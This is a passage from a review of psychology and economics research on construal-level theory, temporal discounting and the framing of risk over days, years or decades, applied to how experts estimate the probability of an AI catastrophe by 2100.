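Another possible weakness is that the questionnaire covers only one aspect of abstraction, the difference between how and why, while the theory also covers others, such as how broadly people sort objects into categories. The questionnaire can detect abstraction, however. When Calderon and colleagues told people to think in abstract or concrete terms, the scores differed by a d of 1.42. Of the five measures they tested on a computer, it was the only one that worked as intended. They acknowledge research from 2023 suggesting that a modified version may detect larger and more reliable effects of time.

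The commentary's most important evidence is new. The defenders reanalysed some of the project's data and ran their own replication, and both showed an effect of time. This conflicts less with the 2026 result than it may seem to, because Calderon and colleagues also found an effect of time, which was clearer after the adjustment. The open question is how large the effect is. A big preregistered experiment from 2021, co-authored by Alison Ledgerwood, who also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, found an effect in the predicted direction that was much smaller than the early ones. Even if the true effect size were 0.2, which is above both of the project's intervals for time, the groups would overlap almost completely.

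Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, found a more modest link between time and abstraction. People sorted words by pressing one of two keys, and were faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract nouns and words about the present shared one with concrete nouns. The link largely disappeared with words about the past, although under the theory, distance into the past should have the same effect as distance into the future. The result also concerns associations between words, and a person can connect "future" with "abstract" and still picture next year's painting job in terms of brushes and dust sheets.

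A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but its authors prefer not to call the theory a success or a failure. They propose recording its claims and evidence in a form that other researchers can find and reuse, so that the theory can be revised as results come in. That would help with the problem that the theory can predict either a higher or a lower estimate of AI risk. Calderon and colleagues argue more bluntly that, for a theory this broad and influential, researchers should be able to specify the conditions under which its effects reliably appear.

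### Moral judgments and confident predictions

Choosing descriptions of household chores is very different from judging a catastrophe. The theory's more interesting claims are about how abstract thinking affects people's judgments, such as by giving values more weight.

The closest tests involve moral judgment. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people condemned wrongdoing more harshly, and praised good deeds more warmly, when the acts were distant. Gong and Medin ran replications in 2012 and found the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to resolve the conflict with four larger studies. Two of these varied when the act took place and showed no systematic effect. A third varied social distance, and its results agreed with the 2008 paper.

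The fourth study manipulated abstraction itself. A common way to do this is to have people think about how they do something, which encourages concrete thought, or why they do it, which encourages abstract thought. Gong and Medin's reply, *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, points out that this technique gives consistent results, and that concrete thinking leads to harsher condemnation. This contradicts the 2008 account, which held that distant wrongs seem worse because people think about them abstractly. Gong and Medin could only speculate about the confusing results for time, and suggested that psychologists pay more attention to culture.

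Values might matter in ways other than moral condemnation. Calderon and colleagues mention a 2009 study by Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues in which distance affected how many hours people said they would volunteer. Calderon's team did not test that result or any other effect on judgment or behaviour, because their project dealt only with whether distance makes thinking more abstract.

Their findings still create a problem for this wider literature. According to the theory, distance changes judgments by making thinking more abstract. Suppose this link is as strong as it could reasonably be, so that a shift of one standard deviation in abstraction shifts judgment by one standard deviation. If a later date moves abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, it can then move judgment by only 0.08 through abstraction. But the average effect on judgments and behaviour in the 2015 meta-analysis was 0.526,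 or 0.383 after its correction for missing studies. Publication bias may have inflated those figures more than the correction assumed. The questionnaire may also fail to measure most of the abstraction that matters. Or distance may affect judgments in some way that has little to do with abstraction, a possibility Calderon and colleagues encourage other researchers to explore.

This last possibility matters for surveys of experts. If a change of date alters their probabilities, the weakness of construal-level theory is a reason to look for other causes rather than to dismiss the change.

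The same problem affects the extra confidence in distant predictions that Nussbaum and colleagues reported in 2006. The multi-lab project didn't repeat their work. Soderberg and colleagues found that distance affected predictions about as much as it affected evaluations and behaviour, but they grouped different kinds of prediction studies together, including some on whether people forecast others' behaviour from a long-run trend or from a recent departure from it. A rise in confidence also doesn't show, by itself, that the confidence is misplaced. Researchers would have to compare how often the near and distant predictions came true.

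### From next year to 2100

These experiments involve very short periods. Soderberg and colleagues found that nearly every study that varied time used a gap of a year or less between its near and far versions, with only a handful close to ten years. They also found that wider gaps produced larger effects, by about 0.001 of a standard deviation per extra day, but this rate can't be extended to a question about 2100. Over 70 years it would add up to about 25 standard deviations, which is absurdly large, so the relationship has to level off somewhere. Soderberg and colleagues restricted their analysis to gaps of up to a year to avoid extrapolating.

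Within that year, the effect of a fixed gap also seemed to grow as both dates moved further away, so that the step from two weeks to three mattered more than the step from one week to two. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that horizon insensitivity arises because extra time feels shorter when it is further off. Soderberg and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how researchers ask. People who see two dates together compare them in proportion, so the 366th day hardly differs from the 365th, while people who see a single date may think only about how far it is from today. If that's right, an expert who answers for 2050 and 2100 side by side might treat the years between them differently from an expert who is asked only about 2100. The pattern is fragile, however, because it was no longer significant when the researchers removed the three studies with the latest near dates.

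The participants also weren't estimating anything. In the likelihood experiment, the researchers supplied the probability and measured how people described the tasks. An expert on AI risk does the reverse, starting with a description of an outcome and estimating its probability. No experiment in the multi-lab project tested this, and none involved a catastrophe.

The participants were also not experts. Their average age was under 22, and most of the laboratories gave them course credit for taking part. Expertise could plausibly strengthen or weaken the effect. Soderberg and colleagues found larger effects when the distance was imaginary (0.55) than when participants believed it was real (0.35), and wondered whether this was because the imaginary tasks required more mental effort. If so, a researcher thinking hard about 2060 might be more prone to abstraction than a student rushing through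 a form. But specialists also have far more concrete detail to draw on, which might make them less prone to it.

The chores isolate the effect of distance better than questions about AI would. Everyone knows how to lock a door and will do it in much the same way next year, so a lack of information can't explain why someone thinks about it more abstractly when it is further away. In these experiments, a year's distance appears to make people think only slightly more abstractly.

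## Experiments on temporal discounting

A year's delay barely changes how abstractly people think, but it greatly affects how much they value a payment. The economist Richard Thaler asked people how big a prize they would need in order to wait for it instead of taking $15 at once. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the median answers as $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years.

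Temporal discounting is the tendency to give less weight to outcomes the later they occur. Experts who agree about the probability of an AI catastrophe may still give it different priority because they discount later outcomes differently. Discounting could also affect their probability estimates, which are supposed to be independent of it.

### Constant and falling rates

In the standard economic model, exponential discounting, an outcome that will be worth A when it arrives in t years has a present value of

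V = A / (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of 5%, $100 is worth about $95 today if it comes in a year and $61 if it comes in ten. Each extra year removes the same fraction of the value.

Thaler's respondents don't fit this model. Their answers imply yearly rates, compounded continuously, of 277% over three months, 139% over one year and 63% over three years. Hyperbolic discounting allows for a falling rate:

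V = A / (1 + kt)

Here k sets how steeply the person discounts. If k is 1, the first year of delay halves the value, but the tenth year removes only about 9% of what is left.

A hyperbolic discounter can change their mind just because time passes. Suppose someone with a k of 1 can have $100 on a certain date or $150 a year later. Ten years before that date, the $100 is worth 100/11, or $9.09, and the $150 is worth 150/12, or $12.50, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the date itself, the $150 is worth only $75, so the person takes the $100. The switch comes one year before the first payment. An exponential discounter never switches, because the later payment is always worth 1.5/(1 + r) times as much as the earlier one, however far away both are.

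These experiments are meant to measure the weight people give to a later outcome, not how likely they think it is. The experimenter usually tells participants that the money will arrive, then works out a discount rate from their choices. But participants may not fully believe this. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, point out that a person might die before a payment due in ten years, or the institution that promised it might no longer exist. If someone thinks the promise has a constant yearly chance h of failing, the expected value of an amount A due in t years is A(1 − h)^t, which shrinks in the same way as under exponential discounting, so choices alone can't show whether a person is impatient or doubtful.

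### Dates and delays

How a wait is described should not affect how much people mind it. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) tested this on 90 students at the London School of Economics. The students answered four questions that offered a smaller payment or a larger, later one. One question offered £370 or, nine months later, £450, so choosing the £370 implied an annual discount rate above about 30%. Some students saw the payment times as calendar dates (September 26, 2003 and June 25, 2004), some as delays in months (4 and 13) and some as delays in weeks (17 and 56).

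Across the four questions, students chose the later payment 59% of the time when they saw dates, 27% when they saw months and 19% when they saw weeks. Chance could easily explain the difference between months and weeks, but not the one between dates and delays. The difference between dates and delays also held up in an experiment with 60 students, in which the researchers promised to give two randomly picked students one of the payments they chose. In that experiment, students chose the later payment 65% of the time with dates and 22% with delays.

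In another experiment, students chose the later payment 40% of the time when they saw dates, 19% when they saw delays and 21% when they saw both. Adding a date to a question that states a delay may therefore not remove the effect of the delay.

Bröder and Krauß (2026) report in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* that the effect has since appeared in many replications. They tested one explanation, that a period seems shorter when its end is given as a date. In two online experiments with 140 and 80 people, participants had six seconds to compare periods such as "21 days" and "January 29". The dated periods seemed about 17% shorter in the first experiment and 7% shorter in the second. Bröder and Krauß trust the 7% figure more because the second experiment covered a wider range of differences.

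A shortening of 7% looks too small to be the whole explanation. Someone who normally needs a 30% annual return to wait would still need about 28%. That difference could double the number of people who wait only if a great many of them were close to undecided. Bröder and Krauß do not settle how much of the effect the shortening explains, and they expect people with time to calculate to do much better. Experts answering a survey usually have that time, though they may not use it.

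The date/delay effect suggests that people would give more weight to an AI catastrophe described as happening "in 2100" than to the same catastrophe described as happening "in 74 years". This is a long extrapolation, since the longest delay Read and colleagues used was five years.

### Splitting a period

Measured discounting also depends on whether people consider a period whole or in parts. Suppose someone values £100 due in two years at £72 today. Asked about one year at a time, the same person might say that the £100 will be worth £82 a year before it arrives, and that £82 due in a year is worth £67 today. Discounting in two one-year steps reduces the value more than discounting over the two years at once. Read (2001) calls this subadditive discounting and found strong evidence of it in all three experiments in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*

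In those experiments, people chose between payments. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found the same result with matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good.

Thaler's results could also be explained by subadditive discounting, in which people discount more per month over short intervals than over long ones, whenever the intervals start. His three-month and three-year waits both started immediately, so the longer wait also reached further into the future. Subadditive discounting would produce a higher measured rate for the three-month wait even if people don't become more patient about distant dates. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the length of the interval fixed and change when it starts. In his 2001 experiments, Read found no sign that people became more patient as the start moved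 further away.

The use of calendar dates may also have affected this result. In their 2005 paper, Read and colleagues moved intervals of equal length further into the future and found the hyperbolic pattern when they described time as delays, but not when they used dates. They list the 2001 paper among earlier studies that used dates and also did not find the pattern. So even the evidence that discount rates fall as intervals move further into the future depends partly on how the question describes time.

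### Pollution, illness and future generations

People might refuse to discount some outcomes on principle. Hardisty and Weber note that many people think environmental benefits should not lose value just because they come later. They also cite a 2007 review by Gattig and Hendrickx, which concluded that 30% to 50% of participants do not discount environmental risks at all.

But Hardisty and Weber question the comparison between environmental and monetary discounting. A typical money experiment offers participants a gain for themselves, while an environmental one may describe a loss to other people. People discount losses less than gains anyway, partly because they like to get unpleasant things over with.

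Hardisty and Weber compared gains with gains and losses with losses. In their first study, which analyzed data from 65 people, participants chose between a $250 lottery prize now and a different sum in a year, and between paying a parking fine now or later. They also made environmental choices, such as between 21 days of cleaner air now and 35 days a year later. Across three studies, with delays of one or ten years, participants discounted environmental outcomes about as much as money. They discounted health gains more than other gains, and health losses less than other losses.

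These results suggest that some of the apparent refusal to discount environmental harm came from comparing losses with gains. They are less informative about ethical objections to discounting, because participants were told to consider only their personal preference when answering the air-quality questions. Someone who thinks it wrong to discount harm to future generations could follow that instruction and still prefer clean air now.

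The finding about losses is also hard to apply to extinction. People may pay a fine early to stop worrying about it, but hardly anyone would want human extinction to come sooner for that reason.

Evidence on how people discount the welfare of future generations is more limited. In Voorintholt's *Discounting Beyond Death*, the 138 people who answered an online questionnaire placed less value on welfare the further in the future it occurred.

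### What experts recommend

Governments have to choose a rate for public projects whose costs and benefits fall on different generations. Economists call it the social discount rate. A common way to calculate it is the Ramsey rule, after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

social discount rate = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, a discount on well-being simply because it comes later. The second term, ηg, is the expected growth rate of consumption per person, g, multiplied by η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

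Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked economists who had published on the subject for each of these numbers, and for the overall rate they would recommend to an international organisation. The questions specified a horizon of more than 100 years. There were 197 usable responses, 185 of them with figures. The median answers were 0.5% for pure time preference, 1 for η and 1.6% for growth. In the formula, these give 2.1%, close to the median recommendation of 2%. That agreement is partly a coincidence, because only about a fifth of the economists recommended the rate that their own components implied.

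The economists' recommended discount rates ranged from 0 to 10%, although more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Such differences greatly change the present value of distant benefits. The Stern Review used 1.4%, while the economist William Nordhaus used a long-term rate of 4.5%. A benefit 100 years away keeps about 25% of its value at Stern's rate and 1.2% at Nordhaus's.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how fast economies will grow, and some is about values. Four-fifths of the economists thought that both justice towards future generations and forecasts of financial returns should help set the rate. Those who put more weight on justice recommended lower rates. The trend implies a gap of about two percentage points between someone who relies only on justice and someone who relies only on returns.

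Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. The average recommended discount rate was 2.27% in both groups, but the philosophers' median for pure time preference was zero. The match in averages is not strong evidence, because only 15 of the 29 philosophers gave any figures. The later version of the study, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), cautions that the apparent agreement hides important differences over ethics.

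Judgments about probability also affect these discount rates. The most common reason experts gave for wanting pure time preference above zero was that society might not survive to enjoy the benefits. One economist suggested adding about 0.2% for catastrophic risk. An analyst who uses such a rate and also multiplies future benefits by the chance that humanity survives counts the same risk twice.

### Same probability, different ranking

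Suppose two experts agree in 2026 that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2076 that would kill 100 million people, and a 10% chance of a pandemic in 2031 that would kill 50 million. The expected deaths are ten million from AI and five million from the pandemic. The experts have to decide which disaster is more important to prevent, and they disagree only about pure time preference. Pure time preference is the relevant part of the discount rate because the other part concerns the value of extra money to richer people, not the value of their lives.

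| Pure time preference | AI catastrophe in 2076 | Pandemic in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 10.0 million | 5.0 million |
| 0.5% a year | 7.8 million | 4.9 million |
| 2% a year | 3.7 million | 4.5 million |

The table shows expected deaths after discounting. An expert who doesn't discount, or who uses the economists' median rate of 0.5%, ranks AI first. An expert who uses 2% ranks the pandemic first. The order changes at about 1.6%, well within the range of the economists' answers.

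A reader who saw only the rankings might conclude that the expert with the 2% rate doubts the AI forecast. A question such as "How serious is the risk from AI?" is ambiguous in the same way, because respondents can reasonably include both probability and weight in their answers.

### Could discounting change a stated probability?

An expert who believed there was a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2076 might report 3.7% if they mistakenly discounted the probability at 2% a year. At 0.5% a year, they would report 7.8%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. At 30% a year, a rate like those people apply to money in laboratory experiments, they would report about one in five million, and the distortion would be unmistakable.

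Existing forecasts can't show whether temporal discounting distorts experts' estimates of AI risk. The yearly risk implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's survey halves after 2050. Experts could have produced this pattern by letting discounting of around 2% a year affect their probability estimates, but an expected decline in the danger or disagreement within the panel could also explain it.

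The experiments described above mostly measured preferences, so they don't test for a leak directly. There is some evidence of a link in the other direction. Jiang and Dai (2021), whom Bröder and Krauß cite, concluded that a delay affects people's choices partly through the risk they perceive in it.

Read and colleagues ran one informal test in which the way a future time was described affected a factual estimate. On December 8, they told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a 12-week-old baby boy weighed 13 pounds, and asked them to guess his weight at a later time. Students who read "when he is 36 weeks old" guessed 29.3 pounds on average, while those who read "on May 5" guessed 24.7. Read and colleagues suggest that the date made the wait seem shorter, so students allowed the baby less time to grow.

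However, a baby who is 12 weeks old on December 8 reaches 36 weeks in late May, not on May 5. Unless the published date is a misprint, the students who saw it were right to give a lower weight. At the growth rate implied by the other group's guesses, the 20-day difference accounts for about two of the 4.6 pounds between the groups. The remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance with about 60 students.

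Even if the result is sound, it concerns how long a period seems rather than how much people discount later outcomes, and the two could affect AI forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose researchers randomly assigned experts to give the probability of extinction "by 2100" or "within 74 years". If the period seems longer when described as "74 years", experts should give higher estimates because there seems to be more time for a catastrophe. But if that wording also makes them discount later outcomes more, and this affects their probability estimates, the estimates should be lower. The two effects could cancel out, so the researchers would also need to ask separately how much weight each expert gives to later outcomes.

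### Rates that people can defend

An expert can give reasons for a considered discount rate, even if others reject those reasons. Some philosophers and economists argue that when something happens has no moral significance in itself, and Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later well-being. But one philosopher in Nesje and colleagues' survey thought it acceptable to care more about people who are nearer and dearer to us. Another objection to a zero discount rate is that it could require severe sacrifices from people alive today, because so many people may live later.

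A discount rate that falls with distance can also be reasonable. Declining rates were among the topics economists raised most often in Drupp and colleagues' survey, and one argument for them is that nobody knows what the right rate will be in the far future. Abandoning a plan merely because its date has come closer is harder to justify. Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, notes that such inconsistency lets a competitor exploit a person by repeatedly buying something from them when they value it too little and selling it back when they value it more.

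Discounting that changes with the wording is even harder to defend, because the outcome and its date stay the same. An expert in 2026 might have good reasons to care less about a catastrophe in 2066 than about one next year, but those reasons apply equally when the 2066 catastrophe is described as happening "in 40 years".

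## Experiments that describe the same risk over days, years or decades

Rewording the period of a risk can change how dangerous it seems, just as rewording a delay can change how much people value a later payment. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 0.003% chance of flooding on any one day and a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. These figures describe the same risk if the danger is the same every year, but they don't worry people equally.

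Most experiments on this come from health campaigns, road safety and insurance. They usually tell people about a risk and measure how they react, whereas a survey of AI experts asks them to estimate the risk themselves.

### Every day or every year

In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) gave students messages about a health problem that affected "a significant number of people" either every day or every year. The students then estimated their own risk on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows their average answers.

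| Subject of the message | "Every day" | "Every year" |
|---|---|---|
| Catching mononucleosis | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| Harm from mobile-phone radiation | 67.9 | 25.6 |
| Succumbing to heart disease | 55.5 | 41.6 |
| Averting heart disease | 33.6 | 41.6 |

The first two experiments had 46 and 64 students. The third had 153 but split them among eight versions of the message about heart disease, so each figure in the last two rows comes from only about 19 people.

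Chandran and Menon expected these results based on construal-level theory. In their account, "every day" makes a threat feel near and concrete, and students in the third experiment rated the daily threat as nearer and easier to picture. When the message was about people who avoid heart disease, the daily wording made safety feel near instead, and risk estimates fell.

The theory has since done badly in large replications, and there is a simpler explanation. A significant number of people falling ill every day adds up to far more illness over a year than a significant number falling ill every year. When Chandran and Menon asked what "a significant number" meant, students who had read the daily version inferred that a higher proportion of people were at risk. Part of the gap may therefore come from students sensibly interpreting a vague message. The same reasoning explains the reversal, since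 many people averting heart disease every day is good news.

In the mononucleosis experiment, students also estimated the risk to the average undergraduate, and those estimates hardly differed between the daily and yearly versions (25.9 and 21.3). The yearly wording seems mostly to have let students believe that they were less likely than others to get the illness. In the phone experiment, though, the yearly wording also lowered the estimates for the average undergraduate, from 71.9 to 45.2.

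In *How to make a risk seem riskier*, Bonner and Newell (2008) asked 48 students to rate 11 causes of death in Australia twice, a week apart, once with daily figures and once with yearly ones. Cancer, for example, was described as killing either 100 people every day or 36,500 every year. All 11 causes seemed riskier with the yearly figures, with an average rating of 14.5 out of 25, compared with 13.2 for the daily figures.

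Bonner and Newell attribute this to ratio bias, in which people react to the size of a count and neglect the total it is taken from. They describe an earlier experiment by Yamagishi in which people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high. But 18 of Bonner and Newell's 48 students gave higher average ratings to the daily wording, and Chandran and Menon mention two other experiments of their own in which the risk seemed greater with the daily wording even when the figures were equivalent.

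*Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception, Attitude, Behavioral Intention* (Huang and Xu, 2024) combined 97 results from experiments with 6,808 people. On average, messages that stressed near consequences were slightly more persuasive than those that stressed distant ones, with a correlation of 0.066, or a d of about 0.13. The effect was somewhat larger for perceived risk (a d of about 0.2, from 14 results) and similar for people's intentions to act. Huang and Xu found no effect on attitudes or actual behaviour. In Chandran and Menon's phone experiment, the difference in perceived risk was about 1.6 standard deviations, eight times the average for perceived risk in Huang and Xu.

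The effect was stronger outside student samples, in campaigns against smoking and drinking, and when the messages named specific times in the near and distant future. However, messages about near and distant consequences may describe different harms, such as what smoking does to someone this year and what it does decades later. A reader can reasonably care more about the harm that comes sooner, so the average effect combines justified reactions to different harms with the effects of wording alone.

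### How small risks add up

"Every day" and "every year" are both fairly short periods, and the question about AI is more often whether people grasp what happens over decades. The classic study concerns seat belts, which few American motorists wore in the 1970s. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suspected that motorists were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But an average American would make about 40,000 trips in 50 years, and the chance of at least one disabling injury over that many trips is

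1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 = 0.33

The chance of dying in an accident is about 1%.

The psychologists gave 41 of their 79 participants the single-trip probabilities and the rest the lifetime probabilities. Four people in the single-trip group (10%) expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. A law requiring belts or air bags was supported by 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

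Each group also read an argument. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that wearing them was "quite important", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the longer period from the effect of the arguments.

A larger follow-up gave mixed results. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups. Some saw or heard an announcement that one in three people will suffer a serious car injury in a lifetime of driving. Of those who got both the television and radio versions, 31% later reported wearing belts more often, compared with 9% of those who saw an ordinary seat-belt film and 6% of those who got no message. The radio version alone did no better than a film about drunk driving. The researchers also observed participants'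 belt use, which had risen dramatically, but they could not attribute the rise to any particular message.

In experiments on floods, describing a risk over a longer period has consistently made it seem greater. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found this in two studies that compared information about one year with information about a longer period, such as 30 years. In a third study, feelings also mattered, as people who had looked at photographs of flooded houses perceived more risk than a control group.

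*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested whether cumulative probabilities also change decisions. In six experiments with financial incentives, people chose between a certain loss, much like an insurance premium, and a small chance of a far bigger one. Stating the cumulative probability of the bigger loss led more people to choose the certain loss. The effect lasted when people decided repeatedly and learned each time whether the bigger loss had occurred, even though people often ignore stated probabilities once they have experience to go on.

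A longer period normally comes with a larger probability, so Chaudhry and colleagues also examined the two separately. A 26% chance of a flood over 200 years is a yearly risk of about 0.15%, compared with about 1% for a 26% chance over 30 years. They found that the probability strongly affected people's choices, but less so when the period was longer. This suggests that people took some account of the period, but not that they adjusted for it correctly.

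Another way to describe the same flood is by how often it comes on average. *The Effects of "Time" and "Probability" Formats on Risk Perception and Decision-Making* (2026) compared descriptions like "a 1% chance each year" with ones like "a 100-year flood". Descriptions of the second kind made the risk seem smaller for extremely unlikely events and larger for somewhat likelier ones. The difference faded as probabilities approached 50%.

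### Why people overlook the total

People may overlook how risk accumulates because the risk on each occasion is too small to attract attention. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argue that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and couldn't get on with their lives if they worried about every remote danger. They had seen people neglect unlikely losses in a farm management game that offered insurance against five hazards, each with the same expected loss. Only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980.

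Experience reinforces the habit, because each safe trip without a seat belt saves a little effort and does no harm, while each safe trip with one brings discomfort and no visible benefit. Cumulative risk is also hard to calculate. Chaudhry and colleagues cite several studies in which people underestimated how much repeated exposure raises a risk, even when they had to think about the longer period.

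The relevant period depends on the decision and isn't always the longest one. Someone taking out a 30-year mortgage needs to know the 30-year flood risk, but a tenant leaving next summer doesn't. Slovic and colleagues point out that safety officials consider millions of trips while a motorist considers the next one, and that each has some justification.

### When the parts exceed the whole

People who fail to add up small risks give an estimate for a long period that is too low compared with their estimates for its parts. Psychologists call probability judgments subadditive when the estimates for the parts of an event sum to more than the estimate for the whole. For example, an expert's judgments would be subadditive if they gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2050, 6% between 2051 and 2100, and 8% by 2100, because the first two figures sum to 12% and the third should equal that sum. Subadditive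 discounting is similar, but concerns how much an outcome matters rather than how likely it is.

For events that can recur, the yearly probabilities should add up to more than the probability of at least one event over the whole period. A 1% flood risk each year adds up to 30% over thirty years, but the chance of at least one flood is 26%, because the sum counts a future with several floods more than once.

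Physicians showed this inconsistency in a 1995 experiment by Donald Redelmeier and colleagues, who described a heart attack patient and asked each physician for the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the averages should have totalled 100%, but they came to 164%.

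A likely reason is that a specific question brings to mind possibilities that a general one leaves out. The 1985 review by Slovic and colleagues describes an experiment in which people looked at a diagram of reasons a car might not start and judged how complete it was. They gave about the same ratings when half of the causes were missing. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were about as insensitive to the gaps. Similarly, "by 2100" might make an AI researcher think of one familiar takeover scenario, while a question about the 2080s alone might prompt them to work out what could go wrong in that decade.

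Rounding could also push the implied total up or down when a horizon is split into shorter periods. Suppose a researcher never answers below 1%, perhaps because smaller numbers feel falsely precise. Seven separate questions about the decades from 2030 to 2100 would produce a total of at least 7%, even if the researcher thought the risk for the whole period was 2%. But if a single year's risk seems negligible and the researcher answers zero, the total will be too low. Nested questions, which ask about a period and its parts together, can expose the inconsistency.

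### Climate change as a distant risk

Climate change has long been the standard example of a risk too remote to move people to act. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) argued that people take precautions when they are worried, and that recent personal experience strongly affects how they judge a risk. She also argued that climate change had not yet alarmed citizens or governments in many countries. If its distance was the obstacle, messages that made it feel closer should help.

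In 2023, Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute argued that researchers had overestimated how distant climate change seems to people. Where people already see it as happening here and now, a campaign to make it seem closer can do little to change their view, and a lack of action needs another explanation, such as cost or the belief that one person's efforts make no difference.

Even where people who feel closer to climate change are more concerned about it, the closeness may not cause the concern. People who are already concerned may pay more attention to local floods and heatwaves, which would make the problem feel closer, and political views could affect both. To test whether closeness has an effect, researchers have to change how close the problem feels for a randomly chosen group. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, note that experimental attempts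 to reduce psychological distance have had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour.

Climate change may also be a poor guide to AI, because it is already under way and people can experience heatwaves and floods. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so a person can believe that one may come in 2028 and still find it hard to imagine.

### Making unfamiliar risks feel close

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to replace the missing experience with a story. Their program, the As-If Machine, asks people about their circumstances, then uses AI to generate an event, such as a cyberattack, and its likely consequences for their lives. People write the story themselves, and the program suggests phrases whenever they pause. The AI mostly contributed concrete details, while the participants added feelings and a first-person point of view.

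The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to the grants that pay for doctors' training. A second group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the program to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same three conditions, but its topic was an attack on the satellites used for everyday navigation and communication. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

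| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount. Support for spending on satellite security rose substantially, but support for science funding barely changed. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less polarising. They also switched from measuring support with two questions to using seven sliders, which left more room for answers to rise, so the change in measurement may explain some of the difference.

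The stories had smaller effects on closeness, and almost none on policy support, among people who already knew more about science funding. In the satellite experiment, the better-informed participants still changed their views, though less than the others.

People who felt closer to the risk also tended to support the policy more, and this feeling of closeness statistically accounted for 59% of the program's effect on attitudes relative to reading a story. But the researchers randomised only the writing task, not how close people felt to the risk. Writing about a satellite attack may also teach people how much they depend on satellites, which is a good reason to want satellites protected.

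The As-If Machine shows that a risk can be made to feel closer without changing its date, so it tests vividness and personal relevance more than horizon framing. Because it measured feelings and policy preferences, its results don't show whether participants came to think an attack was more likely.

### From warnings to probabilities

Extra worry can be a success for a health campaign if it leads people to protect themselves, but in a survey of experts the probability is what matters. Rewording "within 74 years" as "by 2100" would distort an expert's estimate if it moved the estimate from 10% to 15%, but not if it made the expert more worried and left the estimate at 10%.

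Many of these experiments measured something in between. Bonner and Newell asked participants to rate risk from "no risk at all" to "highest possible risk", a scale that could cover both likelihood and severity. Chandran and Menon asked for a number out of 100, but their participants were students who had very little information about the hazard.

The findings about accumulation apply most directly to readers of experts' forecasts. If the annual risk stays constant, 0.14% a year and 10% by 2100 describe the same risk. The seat-belt and flood experiments suggest that a minister or a funder would take the second figure more seriously.

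It is less clear whether the experts themselves neglect accumulation. Many of them know how to compound a probability, but they may not do so if a question covers only next year and the answer seems negligible. There is better evidence of subadditivity among professionals, since the physicians and the mechanics both made such errors in their own fields. Neither group studied AI, but AI forecasts could be more vulnerable to these errors, because human extinction is much less familiar than heart attacks or faulty cars and researchers have no past cases to check their forecasts against.

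The contrast between "every day" and "every year" probably matters least. Those messages described harms that happen repeatedly to many people, and ratio bias depends on a count of victims. A question about extinction before 2100 describes a single event and gives no count of victims.

It is hard to predict from the As-If Machine how vivid stories would affect expert forecasts. Knowing the subject well reduced the effect in the experiment on science funding, and experts know their subject well, but many of them also spend much time reading and writing scenarios about AI. A useful experiment would have one group of researchers write a detailed story in which an AI system takes over in 2040, and another group write an equally detailed one in which people stop it. If the first group then gave a higher probability of takeover by 2100, vividness would be affecting their forecasts, unless they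 had also thought of new arguments while writing. Asking both groups to list their reasons would help distinguish the effect of vividness from that of new arguments.

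## Surveys of AI researchers that varied the time wording

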